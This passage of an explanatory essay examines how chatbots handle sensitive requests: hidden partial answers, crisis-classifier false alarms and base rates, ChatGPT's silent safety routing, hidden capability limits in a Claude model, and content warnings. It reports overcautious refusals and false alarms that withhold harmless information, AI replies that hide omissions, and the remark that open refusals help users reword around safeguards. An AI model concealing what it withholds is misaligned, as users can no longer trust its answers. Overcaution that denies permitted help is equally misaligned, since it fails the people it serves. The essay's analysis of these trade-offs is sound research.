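Still, people may have liked partial compliance for its content. It gave them some information on the subject they had asked about, which none of the open refusals did. Redirection comes closest to an honest version of partial compliance, and its satisfaction score was 1.3 points lower. But redirection offered information on a related, safer topic, so the gap reflects a difference in content as well as in openness.

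A better test would add a response that gives the same general information, then a sentence such as "I've left out the specific steps." If satisfaction stayed near 4.1, chatbots could disclose the omission with almost no loss of satisfaction. If it fell to around 2.8, the score for redirection, then most of the partial answer's appeal came from hiding the omission. The test should also last for several turns, so that people can ask for what is missing.

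Hiding a refusal can itself be dangerous. Suppose a parent asks how many painkillers would harm a toddler who has just swallowed some. If the AI gives a partial answer, explaining accurately that the danger depends on the drug, the amount and the child's weight, the parent may think that is all there is to know. An open refusal, such as "I can't give you an amount, so call poison control now", is less pleasant to read but much more useful.

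Concealing a refusal can also have advantages. An open refusal shows people who mean harm that their wording triggered it, which may help them find wording that doesn't. A vague answer may also spare a fragile user the shame that U1 described. The case for concealment is therefore strongest when the user may be a danger to someone else. It is weakest when the user needs to get what was left out from another source, as with many protective interventions, whose whole purpose is to send the user to better help.

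Being open about a refusal may also affect whether people come to accept it. U2 told Tang and colleagues that when ChatGPT shuts him down, he takes it as a sign that he is too agitated, and knowing there was a reason helps him calm down. He could reconsider the refusal only because he knew about it. A user whose answer is trimmed without notice is spared the anger but gets no signal that something may be wrong.

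For now, few users are likely to encounter partial compliance. Li and colleagues found it in only 4% of replies to harmful requests, even though they counted any incomplete answer, whether or not the model admitted the gap. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots using reward models, which score possible replies, and the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance last. Training on users' own ratings would push chatbots the other way, towards vague answers that look complete. Nahar and colleagues warn that such training could also teach chatbots to guess at factual questions instead of admitting that they don't know.

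## False alarms and the people they reach

A protective intervention can reach far more people who are safe than people in danger, even if the software that triggers it classifies nearly everyone correctly. Few users are in danger at any one time, so even a small error rate among the rest produces many false alarms. The people who receive these false alarms also have the best reason to resent the interruption.

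### How a classifier flags a message

A classifier scores each message by how closely it resembles messages that people have labelled as dangerous. The company picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. With a lower threshold, the system flags more people who are in danger, but also more people who are fine.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes how crises were detected in 2017 on Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and other users help them. Koko's classifier looked for posts whose writers might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm, from themselves or someone else, and gave each crisis label a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.95, the system acted on its own. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post independently,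 which took 77 seconds on average.

Koko's classifier flagged 64% of real crises (its sensitivity) and left 98% of harmless posts alone (its specificity). A user who has just seen a crisis message might care more about how often such alarms are correct, which was 90% of the time in Koko's test set of more than 10,000 posts.

That 90% depends on how common crises are. Koko's published figures imply that between a sixth and a fifth of the posts in the test set were crises, and hardly any general-purpose chatbot will have a proportion that high.

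### Why most alarms can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is based on signs in the text, not clinical assessments. As an illustration, suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk and that Koko's classifier, working without moderators, checks 100,000 users once each.

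| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 1,997 | 97,853 | 99,850 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 96 of the 2,093 alarms, under 5%, are correct. The classifier performs as well as it did in the test, but there are now so many harmless users that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber everyone at risk. For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a thousand.

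Newer classifiers improve on this but still raise many false alarms when few users are at risk. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 for a filter from the health company Verily. About half of the 1,800 test messages involved a crisis, and 99.2% of the alarms were correct. Among the 100,000 imaginary users, the same filter would detect nearly all of the 150 at risk and wrongly flag about 800 others, so about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

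Real conversations show the same effect. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied the mental health app Ash, whose maker employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. An AI model that screens conversations for review had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. With just 11 alarms, the true rate of correct alarms could be from about 23% to 83%.

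The illustration includes only one check per user, but people send chatbots many messages. If errors were independent, someone who sent 50 harmless messages through a classifier with 98% specificity would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. But errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary writing resembles something dangerous. *Clio* (2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. A crime novelist or a grieving widow might trigger a crisis classifier every week, while most users never see an alarm.

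Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. Showing about 21 people an unnecessary banner for each person who needs one seems reasonable if they can dismiss it with a tap, but sending the police to 21 homes unnecessarily would not be. This is a reason to use a low threshold for mild interventions and a much higher one for drastic ones.

### How review and context change the odds

Human review removes many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms in the table and uphold 90% of the correct ones. About 286 alarms remain, and 30% of them are correct. But the reviewers can't find the 54 people the classifier missed, and they will have read private messages from nearly 2,000 people who were in no danger.

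Clinicians reviewed 276 of 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025. The screening model had flagged each of the 276 in at least one of four runs, and the app's own classifier had missed them. The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 16%. For another 10,000 conversations in December, the model had to flag a conversation in at least three runs. This left 68 to review, and clinicians confirmed 51%. The stricter rule probably missed few users who needed crisis resources and hadn't received them. In the September conversations with only one or two flags, everyone who needed these resources had received them.

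Context helps because the base rate is higher among users who have already shown several warning signs. If 10% of those users were at risk, again an invented figure, 78% of the alarms that Koko's classifier raised about them would be correct.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system from the company Sword Health that reads each message in the context of the earlier conversation. When its classifier flags something, a second model checks whether the user was speaking metaphorically, exaggerating or recalling a past event. In simulated conversations, the system had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. All its false alarms concerned harm to others rather than self-harm. That is encouraging, but a few hundred simulated conversations can't rule out a 1% false-alarm rate for self-harm. At that rate, false alarms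 would outnumber correct ones by about seven to one in the 100,000-user example.

Experts also disagree about which alarms are false. The psychologists who labelled these conversations mostly agreed on whether there was any risk, but when at least two saw risk, they agreed on which message it started with only 61% of the time. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist did. When they required a majority instead, the share of the same alarms about harm to others that counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%.

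Designers also have to decide what a system should do when it can't tell whether someone is at risk. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a filter for chatbot replies that treats every uncertain fact as a sign of risk. Its rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for an AI judge working from the same written rules. A later revision, mainly to the way the filter extracted facts, raised the share of borderline health prompts that it blocked from 6% to 16%. The two clinicians on the project saw this drawback but kept the cautious policy. Lyu and colleagues had no evidence, however, that the policy catches any crisis that a less cautious one would miss.

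### When users say they are not in crisis

One way to identify a false alarm is to ask the user. Koko asked the 1,580 people whose posts it had flagged, and 34.5% did not accept that they were in crisis. Of these, 281 said the system had misclassified them, and 264 said they had been writing about someone else.

Some hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried the crisis services it had listed. Among those who answered, 40.7% of the people who had said they were misclassified had tried them, as had 47.8% of those who had been writing about someone else. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate among people who had accepted that they were in crisis, so a denial is weak evidence of a false alarm.

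A user's claim to have been misclassified is still some evidence of a false alarm. Only about 110 of the 281 people who made that claim answered the follow-up, and those who had used a crisis service may have been more likely to reply. If none of the others used one, the rate of use across the whole group was about 16%. Someone worried about a friend might also contact a crisis line for advice, which would be consistent with what they had told Koko.

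More of the denials may have been true than Jaroszewski and colleagues assumed. They expected about 9.5% of flags to be wrong, because that was the rate in the test set. But Koko flagged only 5.4% of the users who posted, which suggests crises were much rarer in the app than in the test. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, between a quarter and a third of its flags would have been false before moderators removed any. This estimate is rough, because the test counted posts and the trial counted users, but it is close to the share of people who denied a crisis.

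Some disagreements may be about what "crisis" means. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people about a crisis of their own, and only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time. The most common trigger was a painful event in a relationship, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. A suicide-prevention message would have been a false alarm for most of these people, even though they needed help.

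Koko's designers decided not to argue with users who said they weren't in danger. They couldn't know who was mistaken, and they feared that contradicting people would seem dismissive and put them off seeking help.

### What it is like to be misread

U6, a user interviewed by Tang and colleagues, relied on ChatGPT for both emotional support and spiritual guidance. When she was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual, it told her, "I can't break curses for you." Her reaction was, "I certainly hope you don't!" ChatGPT also offered to talk about fiction instead. She found such responses insulting and blamed the misunderstanding on Western assumptions about religion.

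When U5 made a remark about alcohol and ageing, the chatbot suggested he see a doctor. The conversation had felt safe, but now he felt watched, and the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. He thought its safeguards had been built with manipulative users in mind, although most people "are trying to get help". He wanted an AI "smart enough to know I'm not playing it".

U6 felt that the chatbot had belittled something important to her, and U5 felt like a suspect. These reactions differ from the annoyance of not getting an answer. A gentler tone would not fix either problem, because the chatbot would still have misinterpreted what they meant.

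False alarms can also deprive people of harmless information. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which Gemini was less likely than ChatGPT or Claude to answer questions about suicide directly, whatever the level of risk. Stamatis and colleagues put questions from that comparison to newer systems. Three GPT-5 models directly answered all the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while Ash, a mental health app, directly answered only 5% of them. But GPT-5.1 also directly answered 79% of the high-risk questions, and Ash directly answered none. Ash's caution may be reasonable for a mental health app, but it would be harder to justify in a general-purpose assistant that students use for research.

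Some false alarms last longer than one reply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically moves anyone its system estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections. An adult it mistakes for a minor would get these protections in every chat.

Repeated false alarms might teach people to ignore the correct ones, but there is little direct evidence of this from chatbots. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that hotline numbers kept appearing when they were only describing their own past, and that each interruption made them angrier. They wanted to turn the messages off. On Koko, nearly three-quarters of the people who answered the follow-up said the bot had done a good job of helping them, although about a third of them had denied being in crisis. A single false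 alarm evidently doesn't put everyone off, but the trial didn't test the effect of repeated ones.

### Asking before acting

U6 suggested that the chatbot "ask what somebody means." U5 wanted it to say how it had understood him and check whether that was right, which he thought would feel less impersonal. Similarly, one of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed said she would ask a user who had asked where to find meth what they hoped to get from it. The user might, for example, have a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent.

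Clinicians also match their response to the level of risk. Another professional described asking suicidal people whether they have a plan, whether they intend to act on it, whether they have the means, and whether they have attempted suicide before. She might also ask them to rate their intent from one to five. Each worrying answer justifies a stronger intervention.

Koko asked flagged users what was troubling them most. Only those who named a serious concern, such as suicide or self-injury, had to answer questions about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans. The questions stopped as soon as an answer indicated high risk, which happened for just under half of the flagged users. Everyone saw a list of crisis services whatever they said, so no one lost access to help by answering dishonestly.

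In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude also asked a simulated suicidal teenager directly about her intent in their first reply. This seems right for a signal as strong as hers. After a remark like U5's, the same question might be as insulting as the advice to see a doctor, and "What do you mean?" would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that a graded approach improves chatbots' replies to people at risk. Areias and colleagues tested a system that, when it confirmed a risk, gave the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines. Judging by psychologists' ratings, this raised the chance of a proportionate reply from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for a smaller open model. But these figures cover only conversations in which the risk was real, so they don't show whether people flagged by mistake would resent a question less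 than a refusal. So far, the only evidence that they would is the opinions of a few interviewees.

When asked, a user can still deny being at risk to avoid a crisis line or get dangerous information. The Koko results suggest that after a "no", the chatbot should continue the conversation and keep the crisis number visible. It could still withhold details that would be dangerous if the answer were false.

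Better judgement also requires users to give up some privacy. A graded assessment involves asking people for some of their most sensitive information, and someone who already feels watched may not want to give it to a company. The company can avoid some of these questions by using context from earlier chats, but only because it has kept a record of them. OpenAI limits the loss of privacy by keeping ChatGPT's safety summaries for a limited time and using them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

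Summaries can also make false alarms worse. A record of a user's dark sense of humour might prevent one, but a note that mistakes a joke for a threat could make ChatGPT more likely to treat the next harmless request as dangerous. In OpenAI's tests the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. The summaries improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations by 39%, but those tests used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and OpenAI's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. Users' indifference to the summaries in everyday chats is weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because few of those chats would involve a user with a mistaken warning on record.

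## Announcing a switch or making it silently

When a message looks worrying, a company can pass it to a more careful model instead of refusing to answer or asking what the user meant. This seems to suit systems where most alarms are false, because people who were never at risk still get an answer. The company must decide whether to tell users that a different model answered. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching models in ChatGPT without saying so in the chat, and users found out within weeks.

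### How ChatGPT's safety routing began

That August, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people had become attached to. It brought GPT-4o back within days, after protests. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI's reason for using them was that they had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to trick. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the company also faced lawsuits in the United States alleging that ChatGPT had assisted a teenager's suicide.

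In late September, users examining the technical data behind ChatGPT's replies found that a model they hadn't chosen, "gpt-5-chat-safety", had written some of them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that the system chose a model separately for each message and that switches were temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

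OpenAI had announced the policy in advance but not the individual switches, and it had described the policy more narrowly than it now applied it. The announcement gave "acute distress" as its example of a trigger, while Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone who had read the announcement might expect a switch during a crisis, but probably not after complimenting the chatbot.

A compliment may have been enough to trigger a switch to a safety model. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), reviewed 48 exchanges with a chatbot they called Nexus. The ordinary model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". The exchanges show that the router sometimes reacted to messages with no sign of distress. However, one pair of messages can't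 establish the rule it followed, and 48 exchanges from one person give little indication of how often it misfired.

Naming the model only on request gives users limited protection, because they have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. The system also routes each message separately, so the question may go to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious reply. The news site The Decoder reported that questions about the model's own persona could also trigger a switch. More generally, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure By Design* that chatbots differ considerably in how often they disclose that they are an AI when asked. They didn't test whether chatbots can name the model in use, but that answer also depends on how the system behaves at the time.

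### What the complaints can show

Many of the angriest users were paying for a choice of models. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that was "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off, which Nield compared to having parental controls locked on in a home without children.

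Users complained again in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model. The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most sharply critical. People said the router reacted when they vented about work or played out fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. Neurodivergent users, and others under stress, said they used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and manage daily life, and that this became harder when its behaviour kept changing. One user accused OpenAI of "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who, the user said, were safe and only wanted to vent.

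These accounts don't show how common such reactions were. The Decoder points out that the forum attracts keen, technically skilled users, while most ChatGPT users never explore its model settings. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) has a much larger sample with the same problem. It covers 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and most people who use that hashtag have already decided that they want to keep GPT-4o. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. About 8% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar changes to how the model behaved, but an AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the classifying.

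The complaints also don't show whether routing made anyone safer or less safe. A user who resented a switch may still have received a better reply, and one who never noticed it may have been put off by the change of tone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update to the default model led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress. That figure measures the quality of replies, not users' safety, and it comes from a retrained model, so it doesn't isolate any benefit of switching between models.

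### What OpenAI changed afterwards

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025, GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI would therefore send sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model or automatic model selection to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer sooner. OpenAI kept its policy of naming the active model when asked.

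By November some switches had become visible. Users in the Reddit thread described replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". The label is a little puzzling, because OpenAI uses "thinking" for its reasoning models, and the October notes had suggested a switch to a non-reasoning model. OpenAI may have changed the destination again when it released GPT-5.1, or treated some kinds of message differently.

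Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan to reasoning models in December. The news site Storyboard18 concluded that the safeguard for sensitive conversations was gone, and that OpenAI considered its newer default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, good enough to handle them. The loss was probably smaller, because the October change had already sent most of these messages to the Instant model. The December change also did not help the subscribers on higher plans who had complained most about losing their chosen model.

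Their complaint about GPT-4o became moot on 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. The release notes up to August 2026 list no later change to safety routing, such as a general notice when a switch happens, a setting to turn switching off or an end to the system. OpenAI's last clear description is therefore still the one from October 2025, and it is uncertain how many sensitive messages are still switched to another model in late 2026.

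Another reason routing may matter less now is that the company has less need to send a message to a different model once the default model can handle distress well by itself. There is then no switch to announce, though the user may still notice the chatbot becoming more guarded.

### Three grievances

The protests combined at least three complaints, each of which would need a different remedy: people had lost a model they preferred, nobody had told them about the switch when it happened, and the system seemed to have classed them as fragile.

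Losing a preferred model can anger users even when the company is open about it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts written in the nine days around GPT-4o's first removal. That removal was public and took place in August 2025, before the routing began. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person wrote of losing a "digital friend", and another objected that they should be able to "pick who I talk to".

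Lai also examined whether users who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to demand rights. Among the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned no loss of choice or only hinted at one. Expressions of grief were no more common in the coercive group. This fits reactance theory, in which people respond differently to a threat to their freedom than to the loss of a friend. But the 52% is only 16 posts, and saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to complaining about rights. The 41 posts that described a loss of choice in plainer words used rights language no more often than the rest.

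Advance notice didn't prevent the anger either. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Wu found that posting peaked around that date. The comparison with August is loose, because the February removal was meant to be permanent and the movement had had six months to organise. Still, a polite announcement won't satisfy people who want to keep a model.

The complaint about secrecy is easier to address, at least in principle, because the company can display a notice each time it switches models. Replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" are a rough test of whether such notices help. Users who saw that label knew which model had answered but still objected, mainly because the system had overridden their choice, and several asked for a way to disable the router. The label didn't explain why the switch happened, however, so users might have objected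 less to a fuller notice.

A notice could worsen one grievance in particular, that of being judged fragile. Lex argued that by justifying the router as a response to acute distress, OpenAI "implicitly labels every user rerouted" as a possible crisis case. In the earlier illustration of 100,000 users, a silent switch after every alarm would give nearly 2,000 people who were fine a reply in a slightly different voice. A notice about their wellbeing would also tell them that the system had flagged their mental state. They could then correct the mistake, which they couldn't do after a silent switch, but some would be insulted.

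Wu's figures can't show which grievance mattered most. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Each post could be counted under up to two reasons, and there was no separate category for being judged fragile. To separate the three complaints, a company could randomly vary whether users see a notice, whether they can return to the model they chose, and whether the notice refers to the topic or to their state of mind. No published experiment seems to have done this.

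### A visible switch and a hidden limit in the same model

The closest thing to a comparison came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with both announced and silent interventions. If a request set off the model's cybersecurity or biology safeguards, a less powerful model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notification. For requests about building the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 kept answering, but hidden measures made it less effective. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card, which listed methods such as altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic intended these safeguards to keep dangerous help from reaching others and to avoid speeding up competitors that ignored its terms, not to protect the user.

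The visible switches annoyed people. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, examples of oversensitive filters soon spread online, although Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions. Interconnects still considered the visible switches legitimate and called the hidden limits the damaging part. Ready, a software developer who trains small AI models for a travel website, said that if Claude gave him bad advice, he couldn't tell whether it was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

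Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a user in Ready's position can't tell which replies were affected, so he has reason to doubt many of the others as well. If the switch is visible, he has reason to doubt only the replies that carry the notice.

Anthropic backed down within days and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It added that a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false alarms.

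The reasoning for hiding a safeguard is sound but incomplete. A notice, like an open refusal, helps people find wording that avoids the safeguard, so the company has to flag a wider range of wordings, including more harmless ones. If the safeguard is hidden, the company can leave those harmless wordings alone.

The argument for switching silently is weaker when the switch is meant to protect the user. Some people in crisis do reword their messages to get round a safeguard, but most of those who trigger one are not testing it. They are also in a poor position to work out why a chatbot has changed. An engineer who gets a weak answer can check it against other sources, but a lonely person whose chatbot turns formal may conclude that they said something wrong.

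The Fable 5 episode is evidence about a few outspoken professionals and their work. Nobody measured what ordinary users did after an announced or silent intervention. The episode suggests that people distinguish between disliking a restriction and distrusting the company that imposed it.

### A withdrawal with no switch to announce

A chatbot can also pull back without a router or hidden rule. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues at UL Research Institutes and Sentio University asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. In each of seven turns, the client disclosed one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants put prepared statements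 into their own words and noted whether each reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource or invited the client to keep talking.

Of the 829 replies, only 14% contained an invitation to continue, and these became rarer as the conversation went on. For a client who disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% if the disclosure came in the first message to 0.8% if it came in the seventh. Yet the model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking support, so a user might have noticed only gradually that the chatbot no longer asked them to say more.

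The replies improved in other respects. The model became more likely to name the risk as the user disclosed more. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes this as a rise of about 62% every two turns, but that is a rise in the odds. A model that named the risk 27% of the time, as this one did for past suicidal thoughts in a first message, would name it about 37% of the time two turns later.

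Judd and colleagues interpret the missing invitations as withdrawal in response to suicide risk. Their design can't quite establish this, because every turn added both a risk factor and a message. The model may simply issue fewer invitations in longer conversations, whatever the subject. Seven-turn conversations about an ordinary problem would have shown whether it does. The study also tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders for the seven disclosures.

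A user could experience the change as rejection, whatever its cause. Judd and colleagues worry that people who turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma would encounter it there too, and they cite evidence that asking directly about suicide doesn't prompt suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. But therapists wrote the messages and judged the replies, so the study measured how the model behaved, not how people at risk reacted. Nobody knows how many users would notice the change, feel hurt by it or stop seeking help.

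The study also points to a limit of disclosure rules. Even if OpenAI announced every switch between models, the notices would not tell users when a single model slowly becomes less inviting. A developer would first have to find that pattern by testing whole conversations, and would then do better to correct it than to announce it.

### Whether disclosure weakens an influence

A company might fear that a protective change in its AI's manner will stop working once users know about it. Psychologists have tested whether a similar fear is justified for nudges, which steer people towards a choice without removing the alternatives. The best-studied nudge is the default, the option people get if they do nothing.

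In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document setting out the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say, with one option already selected. Some participants learned about the default before they chose, while others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) also found that defaults largely kept their effect after disclosure, and that disclosure made the people who set them seem more ethical. Asking participants to think through their own preferences weakened the effect more than disclosure did.

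Bruns and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could give money towards reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. It made no significant difference whether participants were told that the default might influence them, what it was for, both, or neither, and the researchers found no sign that reactance altered the result. This doesn't prove that disclosure has no effect, but these experiments give little support to the idea that nudges depend on secrecy.

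Some of this probably carries over to chatbots. If a calmer model helps a distressed person by asking better questions, those questions should still help when the person knows which model is asking. Partial compliance is different, because a user who learns that something is missing can look for it.

The evidence on anger applies less well to safety switches. Someone who dislikes a default can choose another option, so they lose very little. ChatGPT's router overrode a choice that the user had already made and offered no way back, which makes it more like a mandate than a default. Lai cites earlier research which found that people adapted better to software updates, and with less reactance, when they could opt in. Defaults are also impersonal because everyone filling in the form gets the same preselected box, whereas a safety switch is triggered by something the particular user wrote. The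 experiments also didn't involve people who had spent months confiding in the system that changed.

A company can word the notice of a switch to describe the message rather than the user. "We think you may be in distress, so we have moved you to a safer model" makes a claim about the user that is false in most false alarms. A crime novelist could read "A different model answered this message because it mentions self-harm" without feeling diagnosed, because the message did mention self-harm. Someone in real distress would also learn from it that the change of voice had a cause and wasn't a rejection. A button that returns to the original model would restore the user's choice, though some of the people who pressed it would be those the switch was meant to help.

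Switching silently would avoid that problem only until users found out. People noticed ChatGPT's silent routing within a few weeks, and callers find out even sooner when crisis counsellors send help without telling them. Once people find out, they can object to the concealment as well as the intervention.

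## Content warnings and warning pages

A content warning tells people that the material ahead may distress them and lets them decide whether to go on. Unlike ChatGPT's router, it takes nothing away from them, which makes it one of the mildest visible interventions. The United Kingdom has rated films since 1912, as Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues note in *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* (2022), and warnings have since spread to computer games, comics, museums and university courses.

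A warning page, or interstitial, appears before people can reach something they have asked for. They can close some of these pages with a tap, while others block access completely. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds comes from websites and social media, not chatbots.

### What warnings do to mood and behaviour

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, pooled 12 studies of warnings about material that might bring back bad experiences. In most of these studies, people came for a single session, saw a warning or didn't, and then read or watched something unpleasant. In a Heterodox Academy article, *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, the researchers report that the studies had over 7,000 participants in total. They also report that 142 of the 144 effects they analysed came from samples that included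 trauma survivors, so the results don't only reflect people who never needed a warning.

The effect sizes below come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Life in Mind's summary of the 2022 preprint. The study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (standard deviations) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
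| Distress at the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety before seeing it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of a text | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

The interval for distress is narrow enough to rule out any worthwhile short-term benefit on average. The extra anxiety beforehand was brief. Its size is less certain, but an effect of 0.43 would mean that about two-thirds of people who saw a warning were more anxious than the average person who didn't.

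Warnings had little effect on whether people viewed the material. The published paper describes the findings on avoidance as mixed, with warnings either having no effect or, in particular circumstances, increasing engagement with the negative material. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* mentions one such case, in which people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with a warning.

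Avoidance is hard to study in a laboratory, though, because people who dread upsetting material may not sign up, and those who do may feel obliged to look. Bridgland later followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 who kept a diary for a week. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the content. In PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, the researchers call taking part in a lab study "inherently coercive" and point out that the diary results still agreed with the lab results. But the diary study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the warnings made people more or less likely to look.

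### Forbidden fruit or missing information

Bridgland told The Independent that warnings seem to create a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which "when something is off-limits, it often becomes more tempting". This sounds like reactance, but a content warning doesn't forbid anything, and the diarists most often gave curiosity as their reason.

According to Futurism's *Trigger Warning Have a Weird Effect on People, New Paper Finds*, she also has a different explanation: she thinks short, vague warnings leave a "gap in knowledge about what's coming", and people look at the material to fill it. If so, describing the hidden material should satisfy some people without their having to look, whereas a description shouldn't make it less tempting if people are drawn to it because it is prohibited.

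*Beyond the blur* (Simister, 2024) tested this on Instagram's sensitive-content screens, which blur a picture and put a warning on top. Participants used a mock version of Instagram and could uncover any picture. They did so most often when the screen, like Instagram's own, gave no information about the picture, and least often when it included a short description. When asked for their reasons, they agreed most strongly with statements about wanting to know what the picture was. The name "forbidden fruit" may therefore be slightly misleading, because the effect seems to owe more to the vagueness of the warning than to the picture being off limits.

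Most people still uncover images hidden by these screens. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) cites earlier research in which about 85% of people chose to uncover a single negative image, and found that the screens did not deter vulnerable people, such as those with more severe symptoms of depression. That is disappointing for a tool meant to protect this group. But without a blur, everyone who scrolls past sees the picture. If 15% leave it covered, the screen has spared them an image they didn't want to see. A warning above a newspaper article would not have this benefit, because people already choose whether to read an article.

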